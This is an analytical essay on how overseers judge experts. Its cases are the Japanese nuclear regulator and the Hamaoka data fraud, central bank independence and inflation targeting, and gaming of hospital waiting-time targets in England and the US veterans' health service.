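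The NRA has sometimes been strict. From 2021 to December 2023 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault under the reactor, Tsuruga 2.

Critics still question the NRA's independence. In January 2026 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, objected that the NRA's licensing departments include staff on loan from companies it regulates. The group acknowledges in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the loaned staff make up a fairly small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees and may not work on matters involving their own employer.

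The private inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, is more concerned with how Japan regulates. It criticises a "homework style" in which regulators list the events they can foresee and operators try to satisfy the list. The operators then believe that a plant is safe because it meets the requirements. Process-based oversight carries this danger even when the rules are very strict, because the next accident may begin with an event that is not on the list.

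A scandal at the Hamaoka plant has since exposed a different weakness. Chubu Electric, which owns the plant, wanted to restart two reactors in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so it had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face. It told the NRA it had calculated 20 possible sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average.

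Suppose honest calculations usually gave a peak of about 1,000 units, but the company wanted a figure of 900. It could run many calculations, keep 19 whose average was near 900, and present the low figure as typical. All 20 calculations might be correct, so a regulator who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant* reports that the company generated many combinations and chose among them at least 105 times between 2012 and the 2021 financial year. A panel of outside lawyers later found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data.

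The NRA did not notice. It had approved the plant's estimate in September 2023, as The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reports. Nothing suggests that the NRA wanted to help Chubu, and more independence would not have revealed the calculations that the company left out. The NRA could have prevented this selection by fixing the conditions for all 20 calculations in advance or running them itself.

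After Chubu Electric admitted the misconduct, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the authority would scrap its current review of the reactors, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). In September 2026, Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications to restart the reactors. *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that the government was speeding up restarts elsewhere at the time because of rising energy costs. Chubu submitted an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

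The NRA had learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower in February 2025. Chubu had received internal warnings since 2018 but had not acted on them. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this case quiet, partly to protect the whistleblower, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. Officials had been less careful in 2000, when they gave TEPCO the name of an inspector who had worked at Fukushima and had reported that the company was falsifying safety records.

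## Independent central banks and the inflation target

Few legislators could say whether their country's main interest rate should be 4% or 4.5%, but anyone can look up how much prices rose last year. Many governments therefore let experts at a central bank set interest rates and judge them against a published inflation target, often 2% a year. This is the best-developed form of outcome-based oversight. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) treats central banks as the leading model for delegating authority under expertise asymmetry. Unlike a Japanese nuclear operator, which could satisfy every item on a regulator's list and still run an unsafe plant, a central bank can't meet its target by doing the right paperwork.

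Central banks slow inflation by raising interest rates, which discourages borrowing and spending. The full effect on prices takes a year or more, and some people lose their jobs in the meantime.

### The temptation to inflate

A government that sets interest rates can cut them before an election. Output and employment rise first, and most of the inflation comes later. President Richard Nixon's tapes record him pressing Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), for easier money before the 1972 election. But if firms and workers expect such cuts, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

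The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it into a well-known model in 1983. In one version, the government tries to minimise this loss:

½(π − π\*)² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, π\* is the rate the government wants, and πᵉ is the rate the public expects when it sets wages and prices. Inflation raises output only when it exceeds πᵉ, by *b* for each point of the excess. The government wants output to be *k* above its normal level, and λ is the weight it gives to output compared with inflation.

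Suppose the government wants 2% inflation, with λ = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *k* = 2. The table shows its loss in three situations.

| Inflation the public expects | Inflation the government chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2%, as it promised | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.67%, breaking its promise | 0.67 |
| 3% | 3% | 1.50 |

If the public believes the promise of 2%, the government does better by breaking it. The public can work this out, so it expects more than 2%, which raises the rate the government prefers. The process stops at 3%, where the extra output from another surprise is no longer worth the extra inflation. Since nobody is surprised, output is no higher than it would have been at 2%.

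The general result comes from setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero:

(π − π\*) + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

When the public guesses correctly, π equals πᵉ and the excess inflation is λbk. In the example, this is 0.5 × 1 × 2, or one point.

Alan Blinder, a vice chair of the Fed in the mid-1990s, objected that he had never felt this temptation as a central banker and did not think his colleagues had either. If central bankers don't try to push output above normal, *k* is zero and the excess disappears. This is a good objection to the model as a description of central bankers, but it strengthens the case for letting them set interest rates if politicians do feel the temptation.

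### A conservative banker or a contract

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who cares less about output than they do. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.1 instead of 0.5, excess inflation falls from 1 point to 0.2. The government, as overseer, deliberately chooses an expert whose aims differ from its own.

The disadvantage appears when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3 points if the central bank did nothing to offset it. A banker with the government's preferences would allow an extra point of inflation to limit the fall in output to 2 points. Rogoff's banker would allow only 0.27 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.73. He concluded that the best choice is somebody who dislikes inflation more than society does but still cares somewhat about output.

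Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a contract could avoid this trade-off. The banker shares the government's preferences but pays a penalty for each point of inflation. If the penalty per point equals λbk, it cancels the temptation to inflate, so the public expects 2% inflation and gets 2% on average. Because the penalty per point is constant, it doesn't change how the banker responds to shocks. In the oil example, output still falls by 2 points and inflation rises by one.

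Walsh's contract works even if only the banker can see the shock, because the penalty depends only on inflation. The government doesn't have to interpret an expert's report, which Crawford and Sobel showed may convey very little. However, it must know how large the temptation to inflate is and be willing to impose the penalty. Bennett McCallum objected that a government tempted to inflate would also be tempted to waive the penalty, so the contract only moves the problem to enforcement.

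### The New Zealand and British designs

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 set up something close to a contract between the finance minister and the governor of the central bank. The two had to agree on a published target, initially inflation of 0% to 2%. The governor then decided how to meet it, published regular policy statements and answered questions from a parliamentary committee. The minister could remove a governor for inadequate performance against the target.

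When underlying inflation in New Zealand rose slightly above the 2% target ceiling in the mid-1990s, the central bank governor, Don Brash, kept his job. The government later raised the ceiling to 3%. Keeping Brash was probably sensible, since a small miss is weak evidence of a governor's competence or incompetence. But the case shows that a government has to use judgement before it imposes a penalty, even when the target is a single published number.

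Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. The government sets the inflation target, which has been 2% since December 2003, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee votes on how to meet it. Four members come from outside the Bank. If inflation is more than one point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to target. The governor first had to write one in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%. Committee members also appear before the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

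The weakness of an open letter is that the expert who missed the target also writes the explanation, and a finance minister may be unable to tell a good excuse from a bad one. But because the letter is public, outside economists, journalists and financial traders can criticise it. The Office for National Statistics measures inflation, so the Bank can't improve its record by altering the figures, as some hospitals have done with waiting times.

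### Does independence lower inflation?

In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Prices rose by about 3% a year on average in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and by more than 7% in Italy, Spain and New Zealand. Independence had no clear relationship with economic growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to come with slower growth or higher unemployment.

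Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that a central bank's legal independence was associated with low inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, how often the bank's governor changed was a better predictor of inflation, presumably because some governments ignored the legal protections.

These comparisons don't prove that independence causes low inflation. Germans' strong memories of the 1923 hyperinflation may have produced both an independent central bank and public support for high interest rates. Adam Posen argued that where banks and other financial firms, which dislike inflation, have political influence, they keep inflation low and central banks become independent. Others found that the link between independence and low inflation weakened or disappeared once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

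Reforms give somewhat better evidence because researchers can compare the same country before and after the change. But countries often adopt an inflation target after a bad period, when inflation might have fallen anyway. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan found that rich countries that adopted targets improved more than those that didn't, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the adopters' higher initial inflation.

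The gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds indicates how much inflation investors expect. Mark Spiegel found that this gap quickly narrowed by roughly half a percentage point for long-term bonds after Britain's announcement in 1997. Culture and the slow growth of the financial industry are unlikely to explain such a fast change, although investors may also have been reacting to other news about a government elected five days earlier. In a 2010 review of 59 studies, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found that journals favoured significant results, but independence still appeared to reduce inflation after they corrected for this. Independence therefore probably helps, though by less than the simple comparison of Germany with Italy suggests.

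### How long it takes to judge an official by results

Even good central bankers miss the inflation target because oil prices and harvests change unexpectedly. Suppose these shocks cause misses with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a bad official adds 0.5 points to inflation on average. An overseer who sees a run of high inflation wants to know whether the official or bad luck caused it.

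The average of *n* independent misses has a standard error of 1/√*n*. For the official's 0.5 points to be two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance, the overseer needs

*n* = (2 × 1 / 0.5)² = 16 observations.

That would take at least four years of quarterly data. In practice it would take longer, because inflation figures usually compare prices with a year earlier, so successive quarterly figures cover mostly the same months. If each year supplied only one independent observation, the overseer would need 16 years. Both periods are longer than the three-year term of an outside member of the Monetary Policy Committee.

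Sixteen observations also give the overseer only an even chance of catching the bad official, because the official's luck will be better than average half the time. An 80% chance takes about 32 observations, or eight years of quarterly figures. The overseer would also be judging the whole committee, since they can't tell from inflation which member was wrong. The Bank of England helps by publishing each member's votes, but these are evidence of what members decided, not of the results.

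However, an official who adds 2 percentage points to inflation would stand out after a single observation. Outcome-based oversight works best against gross incompetence and much less well against the smaller errors that probably make up most bad policy.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

UK inflation rose above the 2% target in the spring of 2021. That July, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee asked the Bank of England to explain in more detail why it expected the rise to be temporary. The committee's members included Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank, so these overseers had considerable expertise. The Bank first raised interest rates in December. Inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, according to the Economics Observatory.

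As inflation rose, members of the Treasury Committee asked why the Bank had not acted sooner and why its forecasts had been so poor. In May 2023 the governor, Andrew Bailey, told them there were big lessons to learn. In the United States, Senator Pat Toomey had pressed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, in November 2021 on how long inflation had to stay high before the Fed stopped calling it "transitory", and Powell agreed to drop the word.

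Legislators could ask these questions without any knowledge of economic models because everyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. They did need that knowledge to judge the answers, so they could not easily tell whether the Bank had done its job badly or had met a shock that nobody could have predicted.

In July 2023 the Bank's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank, where he attended the committee's interest-rate meetings. He compared the Bank's forecasts of inflation one year ahead with those of other central banks. The table shows root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

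| Central bank | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Euro area | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts were about as bad as everybody else's, including those of private forecasters and financial markets, which mostly missed the surge. Bernanke concluded there was little basis for singling out the Bank and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable given the pandemic, broken supply chains and a 520% rise in British gas prices between the start of 2021 and August 2022.

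An overseer who can't judge an institution's work directly can usefully compare it with similar institutions. If five other central banks made the same mistake, replacing the governor probably wouldn't have prevented it. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. Bernanke acknowledged that any faults in the Bank of England's methods were typical of central banks generally. That suggests the Bank was no worse than its peers, but it is also a reason to worry about the methods central banks share.

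The table also shows that results are less informative in more turbulent periods. If ordinary luck produced misses of 0.64 points, as in the calm years, the overseer in the earlier example would need 7 observations to detect the bad official. If it produced misses of 4.60 points, the overseer would need 339 observations, or about 85 years of quarterly figures.

The review's most serious criticisms concerned problems that no inflation figure could have shown. Some of the Bank's key software was out of date. Its main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to explore alternative scenarios. The Bank tended to adjust its previous forecast slightly each quarter and to use judgement to mask problems in its models, which may have slowed its recognition that the economy had changed. Finding these problems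 required process-based oversight by an expert with access to the staff and their tools.

Bernanke might have been inclined to sympathise with the Bank, since he had spent eight years running a central bank, the Bank's own board commissioned him, and its evaluation office helped with the work. His remit was to improve future forecasts, so he said less about whether the committee should have raised rates earlier. However, he published findings that embarrassed the Bank, and anyone can use public records to check his comparison of forecasts. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

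Economists still disagree about how much better the Bank could have done. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common statistical benchmarks. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, argue that shocks explain only part of the failure. They say the Bank should have realised at the time that something had changed, because its forecasts for the next period were repeatedly far too low. They also claim that a quick statistical correction would have forecast inflation accurately. That is easier to say in hindsight, since an automatic correction can also react to a change that soon reverses. But even an overseer without training could check for a long run of errors in the same direction and ask the Bank to explain it.

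The Bank of England has since begun to publish such checks. In its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), its chief economist, Huw Pill, wrote that the committee's job is to set good policy to meet the target, that people should judge it on that, and that forecasts are only a means to this end. He is right about the aim, but when every central bank misses its target, forecast errors are some of the best evidence outsiders have about whether officials understood the economy.

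### What happens when experts know the public will read the transcript

If results take a long time to show whether a decision was good, an overseer could examine the reasoning instead. The Fed accidentally tested how this affects candour. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting had survived. The Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and soon agreed to do the same for future meetings.

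Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress against this. He said members would stop testing half-formed ideas and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Andrea Prat set out the theory behind this worry in 2005. He distinguished between showing the public what an expert did and showing it the results. Experts who want to look competent may ignore what they know and do what a competent expert would usually do.

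Suppose, as a simplified example, that high inflation threatens in 30% of years. Skilled advisers always read the signs correctly, and unskilled ones do so 75% of the time. Half of all advisers are skilled, and none of them knows which kind they are. An adviser who sees signs of inflation should warn the public, because such signs are right three times out of four. But skilled advisers see them in only 30% of years, and unskilled ones in 40%, so giving a warning makes an adviser look less able. A listener who initially sees a 50% chance that the adviser is skilled will lower it to 43% after a warning and raise it to 54% after hearing nothing, so an adviser who cares about reputation keeps quiet.

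The incentive reverses if listeners also learn whether inflation came. An adviser who sees the signs can then expect an average rating of 43% after warning and only 14% after staying silent, because silence would probably turn out to be wrong. Publishing results thus encourages honesty, while publishing advice before anybody knows the results can discourage it. The Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts helps, since readers already know what happened to the economy.

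But openness could also make experts work harder. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looked for both effects in the transcripts. It used software that sorts text into topics to compare the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, and followed the 19 members who were serving at the time of the change. Each meeting had a discussion of the economy, which members prepared for, and then a more spontaneous one about where to set interest rates.

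After the change, members used about 53% more numbers when they discussed the economy. In the debate on interest rates, they spoke longer but made fewer statements and asked fewer questions, so the meeting became more like a series of prepared speeches.

Some of this might have had other causes. The economy changed during those eight years, and Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings, since newer members have more to prove and publication should affect them more. Compared with their colleagues, newer members became more quantitative and covered more topics in the first discussion, which suggests better preparation. In the second, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent, which suggests conformity.

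The researchers weighed the two effects by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newer members brought more useful information, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates. Colleagues might take up the topics in a well-prepared speech and still miss an objection that nobody wanted to raise on the record.

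Publishing results does little damage to discussion, but overseers need years of results to tell a good official from a bad one. They can judge published reasoning immediately, but publishing it changes what the experts are willing to say.

### Who can dismiss a Federal Reserve governor

Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to remove one, Lisa Cook, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Cook denied the allegations and said they were a pretext for punishing her over interest rates, which Trump wanted the Fed to lower.

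On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continued. According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), it held that Trump had not given her the legally required chance to answer the charges. It did not decide whether the charges were true. On the same day the court overturned a 1935 precedent and let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) described the Fed as the one important exception.

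In October Trump appointed a committee to investigate Cook and advise him whether there was cause to remove her (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). In November both sides asked the district court to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*, 2026). The White House first planned a closed hearing for 5 November. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the new date as 14 December. Cook's lawyer said in mid-November that Cook was not legally obliged to appear and would not take part unless the White House changed the arrangements (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

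New Zealand's law tied dismissal to the inflation target, but the charges against Cook have nothing to do with her performance. There is good reason to allow such charges, since a dishonest official should not keep office just because inflation is low. Non-experts can also judge them more easily than monetary policy. But this makes them a convenient pretext for a president who dislikes a governor's votes, particularly if he also chooses the people who judge the charges.

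Appointing the chair has given Trump less control than he may have hoped. Kevin Warsh, whom he chose to replace Powell as chair in May 2026, led the committee when it raised interest rates in September. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times thought Trump blamed the rest of the board for the increase. Removing Cook, whose term runs until 2038, would give Trump another seat to fill.

### Tucker's conditions

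Protecting officials from dismissal leaves a democratic problem, because voters can't remove them either. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected politicians should delegate to an independent agency only under certain conditions:

- The legislature can state a goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it.
- The public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable.
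- Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy if they ran it themselves.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can assess what it does.
- The agency doesn't have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.
- The legislature's committees can oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole.
- Officials can earn public esteem for doing the job well, which gives them a reason to stick to it.

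The law should also limit the agency's powers, require enough openness for legislators to monitor it, and specify what happens in an emergency.

Setting interest rates to meet an inflation target fits most of these conditions well. The target is a number, most people dislike high inflation, and the Barro-Gordon model explains why politicians might fail to control it. Many economists work outside central banks, and some, like Castle and colleagues, openly criticise official forecasts.

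The condition about gains and losses is harder to meet. By the end of 2021 the Bank of England had bought £895 billion of bonds, mostly government debt, to push down long-term interest rates. Such purchases tend to raise the price of houses and shares, which benefits people who already own them. The government agreed to cover any losses the Bank made on the bonds. Legislators can learn almost nothing about these effects from an inflation target. In its July 2021 report, the House of Lords committee complained that the Bank had not explained them well enough, and in November 2023 it recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

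## Hospital waiting-time targets in England and the US veterans' health service

Hospitals usually record their own waiting times, unlike central banks, which don't measure inflation themselves. A manager under pressure to shorten waiting times can therefore either treat patients sooner or change the records. Managers in England and in the US veterans' health service came under this pressure in the 2000s and early 2010s. English patients were treated sooner, although some hospitals also falsified their figures. In the veterans' service, much of the improvement reported in Phoenix, Arizona, was false.

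### England's targets

In 2000, National Health Service (NHS) patients could wait more than a year for a planned operation such as a hip replacement. The government told English hospitals that by March 2001 nobody should be waiting more than 18 months. It then cut the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005 and to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

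From 2001 to 2005, the government also published annual ratings of each NHS organisation, from zero to three stars. The ratings used about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most. Managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs, while the best hospitals got more freedom from supervision. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production targets. They collected evidence on the reported gains and on gaming, which means meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose.

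| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No patient waits more than 12 months for a planned admission (March 2003) | Hospitals reported almost nobody over the limit | Auditors who checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three |
| Emergency departments deal with patients within four hours | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
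| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services improved from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" their response times |

The ambulance figures showed evidence of gaming. Response times normally tail off gradually, so there should be almost as many calls just over the eight-minute target as just under it. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

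Nobody routinely checked the data, although much of it came from the organisations that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to examine the figures closely, since good ones made them look successful too. Soviet supervisors also benefited when the factories they oversaw reported good figures, and sometimes encouraged the cheating.

The waiting-time limits avoided one flaw of Soviet targets. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a wise factory director might exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. The English government announced its limits years ahead and applied the same ones to every hospital, so a hospital that did well did not get a harder target. However, a fixed six-month limit gives a manager no reason to treat a patient after four months instead of just under six.

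### How much of the improvement was real

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own health services from 1999 and did not adopt star ratings. In March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost no patients on the waiting list for planned admission had waited more than a year. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some English hospitals had falsified their waiting lists, so *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) measured how long patients had waited by the time they were treated. It compared the change in England with the change in Scotland to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. English hospitals also treated more planned patients, and the study found no sign that they neglected emergencies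 or reordered their lists to treat less urgent patients first.

The researchers did find some manipulation: hospitals used suspensions and removals from the list to make their figures look better, though apparently without harming patients' health. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or could not attend, and the time they spent suspended did not count. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), the same team found that the comparison with Scotland depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, although England improved relative to Scotland on both.

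Surveys of emergency patients also suggest that waiting times improved, but by less than official figures indicated. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

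Shortening waits harmed some patients. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result. Propper and colleagues' results are good evidence that care did not decline generally, but national averages can easily miss harm on this scale, so the results don't rule out serious damage in particular clinics.

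### Effort moves to the tasks that count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a hospital might neglect its follow-up patients. In its model, an agent has several tasks, and effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. A bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores similarly argue that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

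Suppose a hospital manager divides the day between cutting waits, which the overseer can measure, and follow-up care, which it can't. Each task benefits patients by ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. On a fixed salary, the manager is content to work eight hours and has no preference about how to divide them, and so agrees to split them equally. A bonus for shorter waits persuades the manager to work nine hours. Since an hour on follow-up care is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, the manager spends all nine cutting waits.

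| Pay | Hours on waits | Hours on follow-up | Benefit from shorter waits | Benefit from follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bonus for shorter waits | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The overseer sees a 50% improvement in the benefit it measures, but patients are 25% worse off overall.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best arrangement even if one task is easy to measure and the agent responds strongly to bonuses. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. That would help an eye clinic only if new and follow-up patients did not compete for the same appointments.

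The example assumes that the manager doesn't care about patients, and that every hour moved comes from something useful. Suppose the manager instead spent one hour on waits, four on follow-up care and three on needless paperwork. Moving the paperwork hours to waits would raise the total benefit from 30 to 40. English waits had been so long that hospitals may have had many such improvements to make, which could explain why Propper and colleagues found shorter waits without a general decline in other care.

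### False waiting times in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, set a goal of seeing new patients within 14 days and wrote it into employees' performance contracts. At the Phoenix hospital, doctors' pay also depended partly on how soon they had a free appointment. In 2013 the hospital's director, Sharon Helman, made faster access her "Wildly Important Goal", and the hospital put up posters showing each clinic's progress. She received a bonus of $8,495 and a 1.5% pay rise, which the VA later withdrew.

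The VA's inspector general checked samples of appointments from that year against patients' records. The table combines results from the inspector general's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), and final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

| Primary care in Phoenix, 2013 | Hospital's figure | Inspector general's figure |
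|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a new patient | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients seen within 14 days | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted | 86% | 59% |

For new patients, the clock started only when a clerk booked an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list. Clerks often printed out the patient's details instead and kept the paper in a drawer, sometimes for weeks. If a veteran asked for an appointment on 1 March and a clerk waited until 10 May to book one for 20 May, the hospital would record a wait of 10 days instead of 80. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list for primary care, and more than 3,500 others were waiting but not on the list.

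For existing patients, the wait was measured from the date the patient wanted to be seen. A clerk could look up the next free appointment, offer it to the patient, and then enter that date as the one the patient had wanted, which made the recorded wait zero days. Of 79 staff involved in scheduling, 30 told investigators that they had entered wrong dates. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

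Some of the improvement may have been real. According to the hospital's own data, the typical delay before a doctor had space for a new patient fell from 231 days to about 24. The hospital began by redistributing 2,501 appointments that were far in the future among its doctors so that patients could come in sooner, although 544 of those patients still had not had a primary care appointment by March 2014. Later, clerks held back requests, which made the doctors' calendars look emptier than they should have.

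The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. It could not establish that late or poor care had caused the deaths.

The problem went well beyond Phoenix. In the veterans' health service's own national audit, 13% of scheduling staff said somebody had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted, and at least one person said so at 76% of the facilities. The audit also concluded that hospitals could not meet the 14-day target because they did not have enough appointments for the growing number of patients. England started with a much easier limit, and its hospitals treated more people as the limit fell. If a target is impossible to meet honestly, stronger penalties will probably produce more falsification and few extra appointments.

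Senior officials had known about the tricks for years. In April 2010 one of them sent hospitals a memo describing many of the methods that investigators later found. But in May 2013 the health service waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules. To expose the false waits, the inspector general's staff looked for the earliest sign that a patient wanted care and counted the days until the appointment, which required no medical training.

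### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated what became known as Goodhart's law while writing about attempts to control inflation through the money supply. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for ...". People change their behaviour once they know that somebody will use the data to control them.

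Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical test of death rates, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that the test would have caught him if he had known about it. He seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he could have kept the death rate among his patients below the test's threshold.

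The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law in the 1970s. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Ambulance staff who changed an arrival time corrupted only the indicator, but hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances also distorted the service, because those ambulances could not go to other emergencies.

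Both laws describe tendencies. A popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is stronger than what Goodhart wrote. The English waiting-time figures don't fit it well, because they became less accurate under pressure but still showed correctly that waits were falling.

### Process or outcome

An overseer who distrusts the numbers could instead ask experts to justify how they make decisions. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify their process and not just a particular outcome. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed its own views.

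In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw in 1992 asked students to divide a brewery's marketing budget between two products. The students then learned that the product they had favoured was doing badly. Those who expected the experimenters to judge their decision process put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. A likely reason is that people judged on results feel a need to prove their first choice right.

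Later studies found that process accountability is not always better. In experiments by Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011), participants estimated a quantity from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer. It gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, probably because people find that kind of judgement hard to put into explicit steps. Much expert judgement may also involve clues that depend on one another.

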